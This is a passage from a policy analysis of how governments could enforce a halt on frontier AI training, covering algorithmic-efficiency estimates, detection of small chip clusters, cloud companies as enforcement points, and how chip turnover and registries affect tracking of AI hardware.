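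The factor of three comes from models released between 2012 and 2023 and covers only pretraining. Later estimates are mostly higher. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of two to six. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* compares published estimates whose error bars run from 1.1 to 300. It gives a rough best guess of ten, with an 80 percent chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) examined models from 2023 to 2025, included post-training, and got 16 or 60 depending on how it averaged the results. It predicts about 20 over the following year, with an 80 percent range of 2 to 200.

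| Yearly improvement | Safe number after one year | After two years | Time until one chip is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3× (Scher and colleagues) | 5 | 2 | 2.5 years |
| 6× (top of the range in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*) | 3 | 0.4 | 19 months |
| 10× (Epoch AI's best guess) | 1.6 | 0.2 | 14 months |
| 20× (MIRI's expectation) | 0.8 | 0.04 | 11 months |

A number below one means a single H100 could finish the run in less than two years. No government could enforce a limit that low, because it would have to track every AI chip ever sold and perhaps gaming computers too.

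MIRI's safety margin would last just under six years if algorithms improve threefold a year, and less than three if they improve tenfold. By then, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would match today's largest runs. The critic allowed for a tenfold improvement, which would take only about two years at the threefold rate. After five years at that rate, the critic's 64 chips could match today's frontier models with about two years of training instead of 50. So if algorithms keep improving at roughly the recent rate, the choice between 16 and 64 chips matters for only a year or two.

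### Whether the estimates would hold during a halt

To estimate how quickly the training compute needed for a given capability falls each year, researchers usually pick a level of capability and look for later models that reached it with less compute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) fits a line through such models when there are at least three. With so few models, one unusual model can change the estimate a lot. In MIRI's data, the compute needed fell by a factor of 2 a year for one level of capability and by a factor of 30,000 a year for another.

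A reader of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* suspected that two inefficient models, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, had produced the high result. The author removed both and still got 16× or 44× per year. The reader withdrew that objection but still thought the method unreliable, partly because developers increasingly train models to do well on the tests used to measure them. The reader agreed, however, that 3× per year was too low for this kind of progress, and predicted that the training compute needed to match one DeepSeek model from September 2025 would fall nearly thirteenfold in a year.

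This kind of progress is called "catch-up". It is how quickly developers can reproduce another developer's results with little compute, often by training a small model on the output of a larger one. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97 percent of the original model's capabilities with about 3 percent of the training. Catch-up estimates show how soon a small cluster could train a model that matches today's best. They probably exaggerate how soon it could produce a new and more dangerous one, because during a successful halt nobody would have such a model to copy.

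Algorithmic progress may also depend on large training runs, which a halt would stop. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found that two innovations could account for most of the gains between 2017 and 2023, the switch to the transformer (the design behind today's language models) and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. Both help more in larger runs. In one comparison, a modern transformer was 6 times as efficient as an older design at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. Some of what looks like steady invention may therefore come from developers using more computing every year. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* describes a related finding by University of Chicago researchers that the largest past advances needed a lot of computing to develop and test.

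If this is right, algorithms would improve more slowly under a halt than they do now. But the evidence is thin. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* ran experiments only up to 10¹⁸ FLOP and extrapolated to runs of 10²³. Better data has also contributed a lot to AI progress, perhaps more than better algorithms, and researchers may be able to keep improving data without enormous clusters. Epoch AI notes that capabilities rose over the past year although training runs grew little. A cautious negotiator would still plan for the number of chips that can safely stay unmonitored to shrink, perhaps at the slower end of the estimates.

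### Restrictions on research

MIRI proposes restricting the research itself. Scher and colleagues worry about sudden jumps as well as steady progress. The transformer alone cut the computing needed for training by a factor of 7.2, according to Ho and others. Another invention of that size would reduce the number of chips that can safely stay unmonitored from 16 to about two, possibly before inspectors had heard of it. A method unrelated to today's AI might need so little computing that limits on chips would be irrelevant.

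Governments would check compliance with the draft's research ban through intelligence work, interviews and whistleblowers. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. The list of approved methods for runs above 10²² FLOP would also help, because if a developer asked to use an efficient new technique, inspectors would know that somebody had done forbidden research.

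Barnett also thinks governments would need some restrictions on research to restrain AI for more than a few months, but he describes several ways those restrictions could fail. Researchers might move to countries that refuse to cooperate. A government that keeps inspectors out of its military data centers would probably keep them out of a classified research program too. And if AI systems learn to do the research themselves, interviewing human researchers will achieve much less.

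The exempt chips make these restrictions harder to enforce. Somebody with 16 H100s could complete about 50 runs of 10²² FLOP a year without approval. Even the largest experiments in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* would take such a cluster only about a minute. Limits on chips can stop a researcher from testing an idea at full scale, which may matter a great deal if the Chicago researchers are right, but not from having the idea or trying it on a small model.

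The draft lets its technical body lower the limit if research restrictions fall short, and Scher and colleagues mention eight H100-equivalents as a possible lower limit. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, halving the limit would offset about seven and a half months of progress.

### How small a cluster governments can find

A lower limit helps only if officials can find the clusters above it. According to Scher and colleagues, data centers with 100,000 chips are easy to find, partly because the press reports on many of them. Intelligence services could probably find sites with 10,000 chips too. It is unclear whether they could find sites with 1,000, and finding those with fewer than 100 may be quite difficult. MIRI concedes that a limit of 16 chips "probably isn't reliably monitorable".

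To find small clusters, officials would have to rely more on paperwork and police work than on satellites. They could require owners to report, search chip distributors' sales records, and interview technicians who build data centers. These methods would work best on owners who bought their chips openly and kept them where the seller delivered them. Smuggled chips may have no records at all. Someone could also build a forbidden cluster from individual chips, which the draft would not require anyone to register.

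How hard a halt is to enforce depends on how much training compute is dangerous, which is disputed. If training becomes dangerous at 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, governments can ignore clusters of up to about 8,000 chips, and intelligence services can probably find most of the larger ones. If it becomes dangerous at 10²⁴ FLOP, governments have to find every cluster of 17 chips or more. The worst cases would be clusters of a few hundred to 1,000 chips, because they could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in weeks and governments might not find them.

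Scher and colleagues suggest that governments could start with the data centers they can find. Those with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents would come under monitoring in the first 10 days, those with more than 10,000 in the next 30 days, and smaller ones later. The 1963 treaty on nuclear tests similarly left out underground explosions, which were hard to detect. But a staged approach would give states more opportunity to hide chips before the deadline for small clusters.

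Finding nearly all the chips may not be enough, because the danger depends on the number missing rather than their share of the total. If governments found 98.5 percent of existing chips, as the AI Futures Project expects, they would still miss 225,000 of 15 million H100-equivalents. If the missing chips were all in one building, they could perform 10²⁶ FLOP in about five days, but they would be hard to hide. If they were spread around the world in groups of 16, they would occupy about 14,000 sites. Barnett lists training spread over many small sites as a known weakness of limits on cluster size.

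### Whether controls built into chips could replace consolidation

If chips enforced the rules themselves, governments might not need to gather them into monitored buildings. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, describe four kinds of feature that could help:

- The chip produces a trustworthy report of its work, such as the amount of computing it has done, without revealing the data or the model.
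- Encrypted connections show which chips are working together and can limit how many may do so.
- The chip reports its location.
- The chip works only while it holds a valid license, which an authority could decline to renew.

A limit on connections would most directly address the 16-chip problem. If new chips could not work in groups larger than 16 without permission, officials would not have to find every cluster of 17, because its owner could not use it as one machine. A license could go further and disable undeclared chips.

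These features would have to resist tampering by a determined owner who has physical access to the chip and possibly the help of government laboratories. O'Gara and colleagues consider this protection essential and still an open research problem. Chip designs and data center networks also differ widely, so no single solution would work everywhere.

Scher and colleagues adopt a development time of two to five years for features that can withstand a competent state that would face serious consequences if caught. Less secure versions might be ready within months. After development, it might take about four more years to produce enough new chips, or one to two years to retrofit old ones. The total would then be about three to seven years for retrofitting and six to nine for new chips. In November 2025, more than a year after the original estimate, Scher and colleagues knew of no significant progress.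 Barnett wrote in August 2026 that monitoring technology still had to advance beyond prototypes and demonstrations.

Even the shortest of these delays is three years, and in that time threefold annual progress would cut the training needed for a given capability by a factor of 27. A built-in limit designed for groups of 16 chips might then be much too high, so engineers would have to make it adjustable.

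Governments may be able to get useful verification hardware within a few years if they don't modify the AI chips themselves. *Verification for International AI Governance* describes a scheme in which they would install separate, purpose-built devices in data centers. They would also build a data center that both sides had checked, where they could analyze confidential records without exposing them. But the scheme would reduce inspectors' work only in data centers that governments already knew about, so it complements consolidation.

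Barnett proposes a similar approach for chips not yet sold. Governments would discourage direct sales to small buyers, who would instead rent computing from large data centers. They would also require the next generation of chips to have a feature that owners cannot switch off and that makes the chips prove their location before they work. Over time, this would leave fewer small clusters to find, but it would not affect H100s already in private hands, and someone building a hidden cluster today would use chips like those.

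## Whether a few cloud companies already provide an enforcement point

Finding clusters of 17 chips matters little if a government cannot stop clusters of 100,000. Most large clusters belong to a few American companies that know who is renting their chips and can cut off a customer. A government might therefore be able to enforce much of a halt by giving orders to five companies, without a registry or inspectors.

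### Who owns the chips and who uses them

Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Google had the most, about 5 million H100-equivalents or a quarter of the total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Chinese companies together owned just over 5 percent. That figure leaves out smuggled chips and any that Chinese companies rent abroad, but Epoch AI doubts that smuggling involves the millions of chips it would take to close much of the gap.

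Ownership figures don't show where chips are located. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* counted capacity by location and found 75 percent in the United States and 15 percent in China in March 2025. Its sample covered only 10 to 20 percent of the world's capacity, while Epoch AI's ownership figures divide up estimated worldwide sales. China's 15 percent in the paper and 5 percent in Epoch AI's figures therefore don't show that its share fell.

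Many companies that use AI chips rent them. OpenAI rents mostly from Microsoft, Oracle and the neocloud CoreWeave, and Anthropic mostly from Amazon and Google. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI used about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, Google DeepMind 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta's AI laboratory 1 million and SpaceX's AI division, formerly xAI, 0.6 million. The total for these five leading developers is about 6 million, although the figures for DeepMind and Meta could be off by more than half.

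For comparison, manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by then, of which perhaps 12 to 16 million were running, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). The rest of the capacity probably goes to smaller developers, open-weight models, and systems that choose advertisements and social media posts, among other things.

| What the figure measures | Share of capacity | Date | Coverage |
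|---|---|---|---|
| Owned by the five largest American owners | 71% | End of 2025 | Estimated sales of five chipmakers |
| Owned by Chinese companies | Just over 5% | End of 2025 | Same, without smuggled or rented chips |
| Located in the United States | About 75% | March 2025 | Sample of 10–20% of world capacity |
| Located in China | About 15% | March 2025 | Same sample |
| Owned by governments and universities | About 15% | March 2025 | Same sample, which probably overstates their share |
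| Used by five leading AI developers | Probably under half | End of 2025 | Chips in operation, tentative estimate |

None of these figures shows whose staff run the data centers and can switch the chips off. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* assigns ownership informally, and outside investors or data center developers may own part of what it assigns to one company. Microsoft also rents chips from neoclouds and rents them out to its own customers. If officials ordered Microsoft to cut off one of those customers, Microsoft could close the account, but only the neocloud's technicians could unplug the machines.

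### What a cloud company can see and do

Governments already require banks to report suspicious payments and airlines to check who is boarding. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) argues that companies that provide computing power could do a similar job for AI. The paper counts companies such as Meta, which mainly supply their own developers, among these providers so that no company can escape the rules by calling its use internal.

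The most reliable record is the bill, which is based on the type of machine, the number rented and the hours used. Customers can hardly falsify any of these. Multiplying the machine's peak speed by the number and the hours gives a ceiling on the computation a customer could have used for training. For example, a customer who rents 20,000 H100s for 60 days could perform at most about 10²⁶ FLOP with 16-bit arithmetic.

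The company can therefore tell from the bill alone that this customer might be approaching a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP and that a customer with 200 chips is not. Few customers rent at this scale, so the company would have few to check.

A cloud company can look at how its machines behave to find out whether a large customer is training a model. Large training runs keep tens of thousands of chips steadily busy, with regular traffic among them and little to the internet. Six cloud companies told Heim and colleagues in interviews that they often collect such data already, to improve their service. In one experiment, software trained on data from about 3,000 jobs could tell ten kinds of AI model apart with 95 percent accuracy. But researchers had run most of the jobs themselves, under more uniform conditions than a commercial cloud would have, and nobody was trying to disguise a job. Even at 95 percent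 accuracy, a company that checked 1,000 large jobs would get about 50 wrong. That error rate is tolerable if a person then calls the customer, but not if the system shuts jobs off automatically.

Heim and colleagues rate cutting off a customer "highly feasible", since cloud companies control both the hardware and the software that grants access to it, and already close accounts. A company could also reduce the number of chips a customer gets or stop a single job.

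However, cloud companies normally can't see a customer's code or data. They can probably detect a large training run, but they can't tell whether its purpose is to make AI safer or more capable. They also can't block one particular model while letting the customer run others. So they are better suited to enforcing a complete stop to large training runs than to enforcing the selective "pacing" that IFP has in mind. Some chips, including the H100, have a protected area that might eventually let customers prove facts about their work without revealing the rest. When Heim and colleagues wrote, nobody had fully tested this in commercial use.

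A developer could also divide a run among several cloud companies, each of which would see only an unremarkable part of it. Money launderers similarly split large payments to stay below a bank's reporting limit. Heim and colleagues suggest that cloud companies share information to catch this, but the government would probably have to require it, since the companies are competitors.

The records also belong to the companies. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that Washington needs a know-your-customer scheme, like the one for banks, to learn how China is using computing power. An official planning a halt would likewise need a way to learn how American customers are using it.

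### What the remaining chips could train

At the end of 2025, the five largest owners did not own 29 percent of the world's capacity, or about 5.8 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold. Suppose a developer wants to use some of these chips to match today's largest training runs, about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, in 100 days. At the chip speed that MIRI assumes, the developer needs:

5 × 10²⁶ FLOP ÷ (10¹⁵ FLOP per second × 8.64 million seconds) ≈ 58,000 chips

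That is 1 percent of the 5.8 million. A run at MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would need only about 120.

Most of the 5.8 million chips are probably in clusters too small for the larger run, or busy with other work. But some are in very large clusters. SpaceX's Colossus 1, in Memphis, has about 300,000 H100-equivalents and could finish the run in under three weeks. Epoch AI lists SpaceX as its owner and Anthropic as its user. An order to the five largest owners would not cover it, but an order to Anthropic would. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranks SpaceX's newer site, Colossus 2, as the second-largest AI data center in the world in November 2026, at an estimated 946 megawatts. The largest, at an estimated 1,037 megawatts, was the Amazon site in New Carlisle, Indiana, which Anthropic uses.

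A government could easily narrow this gap by adding SpaceX and CoreWeave to the order, since both are well known in the industry. Listing all the smaller operators would be harder. Epoch AI mostly tracks sites that will need at least 100 megawatts when finished, and it warns that smaller sites are harder to find and can add up to a lot of power.

Developers may also come to own more of their chips. Anthropic planned to buy a large number of Google's chips in 2026, and OpenAI is reportedly interested in investing in its own computing. A developer that owns and runs its own data center has no cloud company checking its bills. So far, though, the five largest owners' share has risen, from 63 to 71 percent. The number of chips they don't own has probably grown too. Epoch AI expected the world's stock to double or triple in 2026. If it did, and the five kept their 71 percent, others would own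 12 to 17 million H100-equivalents by the end of the year.

Chinese sites are a more serious gap, because no American order applies to them. A Huawei-owned site in Inner Mongolia has the computing power of about 81,000 H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*. Based on its chips' specifications, it could complete the 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP run in ten weeks, though the chips may perform worse in practice. If China didn't join the halt, its developers could keep training there and at other sites.

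The US government also owns large supercomputers. The most powerful known publicly owned supercomputer in March 2025 was El Capitan, at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, which had 22 percent of the computing performance of Colossus. A president could stop El Capitan without asking a cloud company, but foreign governments would have to trust the president's word that it had stopped.

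American companies' data centers abroad are somewhere in between. Microsoft could presumably shut off a cluster in Europe from its American headquarters, but the host government might object, especially if its own companies were using the cluster. The US government has had similar disputes over customer data that American cloud companies store abroad, and Congress passed the CLOUD Act in 2018 to settle the government's right to obtain it.

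### Cloud companies that also develop AI

Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon all develop large AI models. Microsoft also has close financial ties to OpenAI, and Amazon to Anthropic. Heim and colleagues warn that when the cloud company and the developer are the same firm or close partners, they have "unusually strong incentives to collude on false reporting", because both profit from rapid progress. The Federal Trade Commission opened an inquiry into these partnerships in January 2024, though its concern was competition.

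During a halt, Google would have to report on DeepMind, which by Epoch AI's best guess uses slightly under half of Google's AI chips. Google could claim that a training cluster was serving search users, and officials relying on its records might not notice. An independent cloud company would have less reason to lie, but a halt would still reduce its revenue. Anthropic is to pay SpaceX up to $15 billion a year for Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2, and SpaceX might lose some of that if Anthropic had to stop training.

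A cloud company might also be too eager to enforce the halt against its competitors. Google and SpaceX both rent chips to Anthropic and compete with it. Either could shut down Anthropic's training on the first day and take longer to find the clusters that its own researchers use. To prevent this, the order would have to apply the same test and deadline to a company's own developers as to its customers, and someone outside the company would have to check.

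Heim and colleagues propose outside scrutiny and a whistleblower scheme. They also suggest longer-term rules to keep cloud companies independent of their customers, which the government could enforce through operating licenses or access to new chips. Antitrust law could limit the partnerships. These are sensible ideas, but only encouraging whistleblowers could be done within a few days of a crisis. If officials want to rely on cloud companies' reports during a halt, they need to deal with the conflicts of interest beforehand.

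### Keeping hospitals and banks online

The large cloud companies also run ordinary software for hospitals, banks and government offices. If officials cut the power to a whole data center, they might both stop a training run and cut off a hospital's access to its patient records. But training needs AI chips, which ordinary software doesn't use, and the cloud company knows which machines each customer has rented. It could switch off a cluster of 50,000 chips and leave the servers next door running. MIRI's draft treaty would make this easier by discouraging owners from housing AI chips with other hardware.

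Services that depend on AI are harder to protect. Suppose a hospital uses an OpenAI model to write up doctors' notes. In 2025 OpenAI used about half its computing for research and development and the other half to serve around a billion users. If its cloud companies closed its accounts, they would shut down both, and the hospital would lose its note-taking software. To avoid this, they would have to stop only the clusters used for research and development, and they would probably need OpenAI's help to identify them. Customers who use OpenAI's models through Microsoft's cloud would keep their service in either case, because those models run on chips that OpenAI doesn't control.

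Most of the world's AI services could probably continue during a halt. If the other four leading developers also use half their capacity for research and training, about 3 million H100-equivalents would have to stop, or between a fifth and a quarter of the capacity running at the end of 2025. This estimate is rough because nobody outside the companies knows how most of them divide their chips.

The order's effect would depend heavily on its scope. In 2024, OpenAI used most of its research computing for experiments rather than final training runs. An order that banned only runs above 10²⁶ FLOP would therefore leave much of that computing available for finding better algorithms. An order that banned all AI research would cover the experiments too, but a cloud company would find small experiments much harder to distinguish from ordinary business.

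### The first week of a halt order

Suppose the president lawfully orders the five largest owners of AI chips to stop every training run above 10²⁶ FLOP on their chips. It is doubtful that such an order would be lawful today. Heim and colleagues concluded in 2024 that the government would need new authority to make cloud companies halt training runs.

Each company would first search its billing records for customers with tens of thousands of chips, and list the clusters its own developers use. That might take a day or two. Microsoft and Oracle would then tell OpenAI to stop, Amazon and Google would tell Anthropic, and Google and Meta would instruct their own laboratories. Developers would save their models' weights before shutting down, so they would lose little work. If everyone obeyed, most of the largest known training runs in the United States could be stopped by Friday, while hospitals,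 banks and most AI services kept working. Officials with a registry of chips could not do as much in a week, because they would still have to contact the same companies.

Anthropic might still be training at Colossus 1, and OpenAI at CoreWeave, until officials extended the order. A developer without such a contract would struggle to find another large cluster at short notice. Chips were already scarce in the spring of 2026, when Epoch AI reported that rental prices had risen about 30 percent that year. But a stopped developer would still have its weights and staff. It could use smaller clusters to improve its existing models, or restart its training run within days if a court suspended the order.

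The government would rely mainly on the companies' word that training had stopped. Officials could check electricity use at the largest sites, but a cluster that had switched from training to serving customers might use nearly as much power as before. The companies' word might be good enough for a week, while they were frightened and the press was watching. But China, whose developers would still be training, would have no reason to accept American companies' claims, relayed by the American government, that their most valuable machines had stopped training.

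## Whether chip turnover rewards an early start

An official registry would give a government its own list of chips, so it would depend less on what cloud companies chose to report. The cheapest way to build one is to record every AI chip as it leaves the factory and ignore those already sold. Such a registry could still support a halt, because owners replace AI chips within years and the total in use grows very fast, so new chips soon make up most of the world's capacity. Each year of delay therefore adds a large batch of unrecorded chips.

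### How long an AI chip lasts

Estimates run from one year to more than eight, partly because people mean different things by a chip's lifetime.

The number of years over which a company writes off its chips matters very little to a registry, because a chip with no value left on the books calculates as fast as it did when new. Accountants spread the cost of a chip over the years they expect the company to use it. A $30,000 chip costs $5,000 a year if they assume six years and $10,000 if they assume three, so a longer assumption raises reported profits, which matters a great deal to investors. Before ChatGPT, cloud companies typically assumed about six years, according to the South China Morning Post, and many large operators still use five or six, according to Compute Law Blog's *Hardware lifecycle, warranty, and retirement for AI data centers*. In November 2025 Michael Burry, the investor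 who predicted the 2008 housing collapse, called stretching these schedules "one of the most common frauds in the modern era", as Fortune (2025) reported. He thinks two or three years is realistic, and so does Mihir Kshirsagar of Princeton, according to SpaceDaily.

A chip's economic life ends when its owner would do better to replace it. For each chip design, Epoch AI identified the last model trained on it that ranked among the ten largest AI models at the time. For the five designs it could assess from Nvidia's V100 of 2017 onward, the median time from the chip's release to that last model was 3.9 years, with a range of 2.3 to 4.5. Gil Luria, an analyst quoted by SpaceDaily, estimated that chips lose 85 to 90 percent of their market value within three to four years. Nvidia's Jensen Huang said in March 2025 that there were "not many" circumstances in which Hopper, the generation that includes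 the H100, was still good enough.

Huang was selling the next generation at the time. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* reports that chips no longer used for frontier training stay in wide use for other work. OpenAI mostly rents its chips on contracts that keep them in service for several years, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. Rental prices also rose in early 2026, which would be unlikely if there were a glut of worthless old chips. How long a chip is worth running also depends on what else its owner can buy. A company short of electricity has good reason to replace its A100s, Nvidia's 2020 model, with B200s, which do roughly three times as much computing per watt. If a halt made new chips scarce, the same company would probably keep the A100s.

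A chip's physical life is how long it works at all. Princeton CITP's *Lifespan of AI Chips* puts the useful life at one to three years and cites an unnamed Google architect, who said that heavily used chips last one or two years, or three at most. Shilov reported the claim for Tom's Hardware, and Goedecke's *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years* traces it to an anonymous investor's Twitter post, which apparently quoted a paid interview. Goedecke points out that people paid for such interviews have an incentive to sound confident, and that an architect who knew Google's real failure rate would probably have given it.

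The evidence that chips last longer is better, though most of it comes from older hardware. Titan, an American supercomputer, ran from 2012 to 2019. In its coolest section, over 95 percent of the processors survived three years. After six years, more than 90 percent of those in the best-cooled positions still worked, as did more than 60 percent of those in the worst-cooled positions. Google has said that it runs eight-year-old AI chips at full utilization. In February 2026 the head of Amazon's cloud business said it had never retired an A100 server.

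Newer chips run hotter and may fail sooner. SpaceDaily cites a 9 percent annual failure rate from Meta's work on its Llama model. If 9 percent of chips failed for good every year, 75 percent would still work after three years and 57 percent after six. The real shares are probably higher, since technicians can repair some of the faults that interrupt a training run. A separate Meta study of 24,000 A100s over 11 months found that individual chips seldom failed, according to the online compilation *GPU Useful Life*.

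### How quickly new chips take over

Suppose officials start recording new chips today. Let *g* be the factor by which working capacity grows each year and *s* the fraction of old chips that survive each year. Then:

untracked share after *t* years = (*s* ÷ *g*)ᵗ

If capacity doubles every year and no chips retire, the untracked share is 50 percent after one year, 25 percent after two and 12.5 percent after three. The share falls only because the total grows, while the number of untracked chips stays the same.

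Capacity has been growing faster than that. Epoch AI estimated that it grew 3.3-fold a year from 2022 to 2025, and Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives the same rate and a total of 17.1 million H100-equivalents. Growth has slowed. According to Epoch AI, the capacity that chipmakers add each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023, when the H100 was new. Growth may be slowing further, but the evidence is not statistically significant and could reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation, Rubin. If additions keep growing 2.5-fold a year, the total will grow at about the same rate. This is consistent with the 2.6-fold rise over one year that Epoch AI's *Data Insights* listed in November 2026.

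Chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. At 2.5-fold growth, the total at the end of 2026 is about 50 million. If tracking starts in January 2027 and 9 percent of chips retire each year, the results are:

| Years after tracking starts | Untracked share, doubling yearly, no retirements | Untracked share, 2.5-fold growth, 9% retirement | Untracked H100-equivalents still working |
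|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 50 million |
| 1 | 50% | 36% | 46 million |
| 2 | 25% | 13% | 41 million |
| 3 | 12.5% | 5% | 38 million |
| 5 | 3% | 0.6% | 31 million |

Epoch AI's figures for past sales, which run to late 2025, give similar results. They total about 18 million H100-equivalents, of which chipmakers sold 1.6 million before 2024 and 6.9 million before 2025. A registry of new chips that began in January 2025 would have missed 38 percent of that total, compared with 9 percent for one that began in January 2024.

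At 2.5-fold growth, turnover has little effect on the untracked share, which after three years would be 5 percent with retirements and 6 percent without them. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* similarly notes that the last two years of shipments would make up a large majority of the total stock even if chips lasted forever. The argument for an early start therefore depends on continued growth. If growth stopped and owners bought new chips only to replace broken ones, 75 percent of capacity would still be untracked after three years.

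A halt could end the boom, since it might include limits on chip production. If production stopped two years after tracking began, the untracked share would stay at about 13 percent, because tracked and untracked chips would wear out at the same rate.

Measuring the registry's coverage by share of capacity also makes it look more complete than it is. A B200 counts as about 2.5 H100s, so new chips' share of the world's capacity grows faster than their share of the chips that inspectors would have to find.

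### Why the number of old chips matters more

A chip generation's share of total computing power can fall much faster than the number of its chips in use, as happened with Nvidia's V100 generation, known as Volta. Epoch AI estimates that Volta chips provided 95 percent of the computing power of Nvidia's AI hardware in the third quarter of 2020 and 2 percent at the end of 2024. Yet by then their combined computing power had fallen by only about a quarter from its peak. At 16-bit precision, it still equaled that of roughly 80,000 H100s.

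MIRI objects to tracking only new chips on the grounds that a forbidden training run needs a certain amount of computing, whether the chips are old or new and regardless of how much computing the rest of the world has. Scher and colleagues set a limit of 16 H100-equivalents for unmonitored clusters, which doesn't rise as the world's stock of chips grows.

The share matters more when AI development continues. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes a "performance effect", in which whoever has the most computing power tends to have the most capable models. A government that only wants to supervise the world's best models can concentrate on the companies with the most chips, which keep buying new ones. A small developer with old hardware would fall further behind every year. During a halt, the leaders stop advancing, so a cheater with old chips no longer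 falls behind and may eventually pass them.

MIRI sometimes relies on turnover too. Notes to a companion draft on the website of If Anyone Builds It say that chips typically last "only a few years", and give this as a reason to control chipmaking equipment more strictly than chips. This is consistent with also wanting to find the old chips, because a few years is long enough to train a forbidden model many times over.

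The physical lifespan of the old chips determines whether they stop mattering in time for a halt. If the unnamed Google architect is right and no chip survives more than three years, every chip sold before January 2027 will have failed by the end of 2029, and a registry of only new chips would then cover every working chip. If chips last six years, the last of the old ones will work until the end of 2032, and few will fail in the first few years because most of the stock is young. At 2.5-fold annual growth, owners bought about 60 percent of it within the past year. With a fixed life of six years, 94 percent of the old capacity would still work after three years and about 60 percent after five. If chips last eight years, as some of Google's have, some of the old ones will work until the end of 2034.

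If chips failed at a steady 9 percent a year, the wait would be even longer. By the previous section's estimate, about 58,000 H100s could match today's largest training runs in 100 days, and 50 million H100-equivalents would take about 70 years to fall to that number. Real chips would wear out long before then, but if a halt begins before 2030, tens of millions of them will almost certainly still be working.

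Better algorithms make the wait even longer. If 9 percent of the old chips fail each year but algorithmic efficiency improves by more than about 10 percent a year, the remaining chips can train a more capable model every year.

### Resale and repair

Old chips become more attractive to a cheater as their price falls. The cluster of 1,000 H100s that could pass MIRI's training limit in 12 days cost about $30 million new. If Luria is right about depreciation, the same chips will cost $3 million to $4.5 million after three or four years. They would use more electricity than newer chips for the same computation, but not enough to deter a cheater. At 700 watts per chip, doubled to allow for cooling and other equipment, and 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity for those 12 days would cost about $40,000.

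Resale is also a chance to record chips that a registry of new chips missed. Most old chips belong to large companies, which have no reason to hide a sale. If the law required sellers to report the serial number and the buyer, an H100 sold by Microsoft in 2028 would enter the registry then. Scher and Thiergart wanted the US government to follow H100 resales closely throughout 2025. The Chip Security Act would cover only some resales abroad.

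Sellers in the illegal trade would not report anything. Epoch AI estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents were smuggled into China before 2026. Customs records suggest that Malaysia is one possible route. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Officials can learn from such a comparison that chips have gone missing, but not which chips or who has them.

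Repairs would create further gaps in a registry. According to *GPU Useful Life*, the chip industry analyst Dylan Patel has said that 15 percent of installed Blackwell chips have to go back to the manufacturer. If that figure is right, a million new chips would lead to 150,000 returns, and each return would need a new entry for the replacement and a record of what happened to the faulty chip. Without a rule on broken chips like the one in MIRI's draft, a dishonest refurbisher could repair some of the faulty chips and sell them unrecorded.

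Repair also determines how long a hidden cluster lasts. Its owner could keep it running by taking parts from broken machines or buying more second-hand chips. If every legal sale required registration, the supply of spares would shrink, and the cluster might fail sooner than the same machines would at Google.

### Adding old chips from existing records

Officials could register existing chips using records that owners and sellers already have, instead of waiting for the chips to be retired. If the five largest owners still hold the 71 percent of world capacity that Epoch AI estimated for the end of 2025, they own about 35.5 million of the 50 million H100-equivalents in the example. Any company that depreciates its chips has to keep a record of what it bought and when. The five could probably turn those records into a list of chips and sites within months if the law required it. That would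 reduce the untracked stock to about 14.5 million, which would take 13 years through retirement alone at 9 percent a year.

For the other chips, officials would have to start with the sellers. Outsiders can make only rough estimates because, according to Epoch AI's account of its methods, Nvidia doesn't consistently break down its sales by chip. In most of Epoch AI's ranges, the highest figure is about twice the lowest. A government could get much better figures by demanding the invoices. But an invoice names only the first buyer, which may be a distributor or a server maker, and officials would then have to ask that company who its customers were. If any company in the chain has closed or lost its records, officials may be unable to trace the chips further.

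Customs records can narrow the search for old chips by country. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that 72 percent of the computing capacity sold since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including Chinese-made chips. So Congress could require most of the world's old chips to be registered without any foreign government's help.

Scher and Thiergart list tracking existing chips among the measures that governments need to begin early. An early start matters most for chips held by small owners. Microsoft will still know in 2030 where it installed its H100s, but if a startup bought 200 in 2023, they may have changed hands twice by then. If smaller owners keep their 29 percent share and growth continues, their holdings will also rise from 14.5 million H100-equivalents to about 36 million by the end of 2027.

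If the United States and other countries began recording new chips in January 2027 and got complete lists from the five largest owners, the registry would cover 96 percent of the world's AI computing capacity after two years of continued growth. It would still omit about 12 million H100-equivalents, enough for roughly 200 simultaneous training runs as large as today's biggest.

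## What a data center license would need to permit a suspension

With a good registry, officials would know which building to go to, but they would still need the legal power to stop the work inside. A license with a suspension clause could give them that power before a crisis. Two events in 2026 show how much American authorities can already do without such a license.
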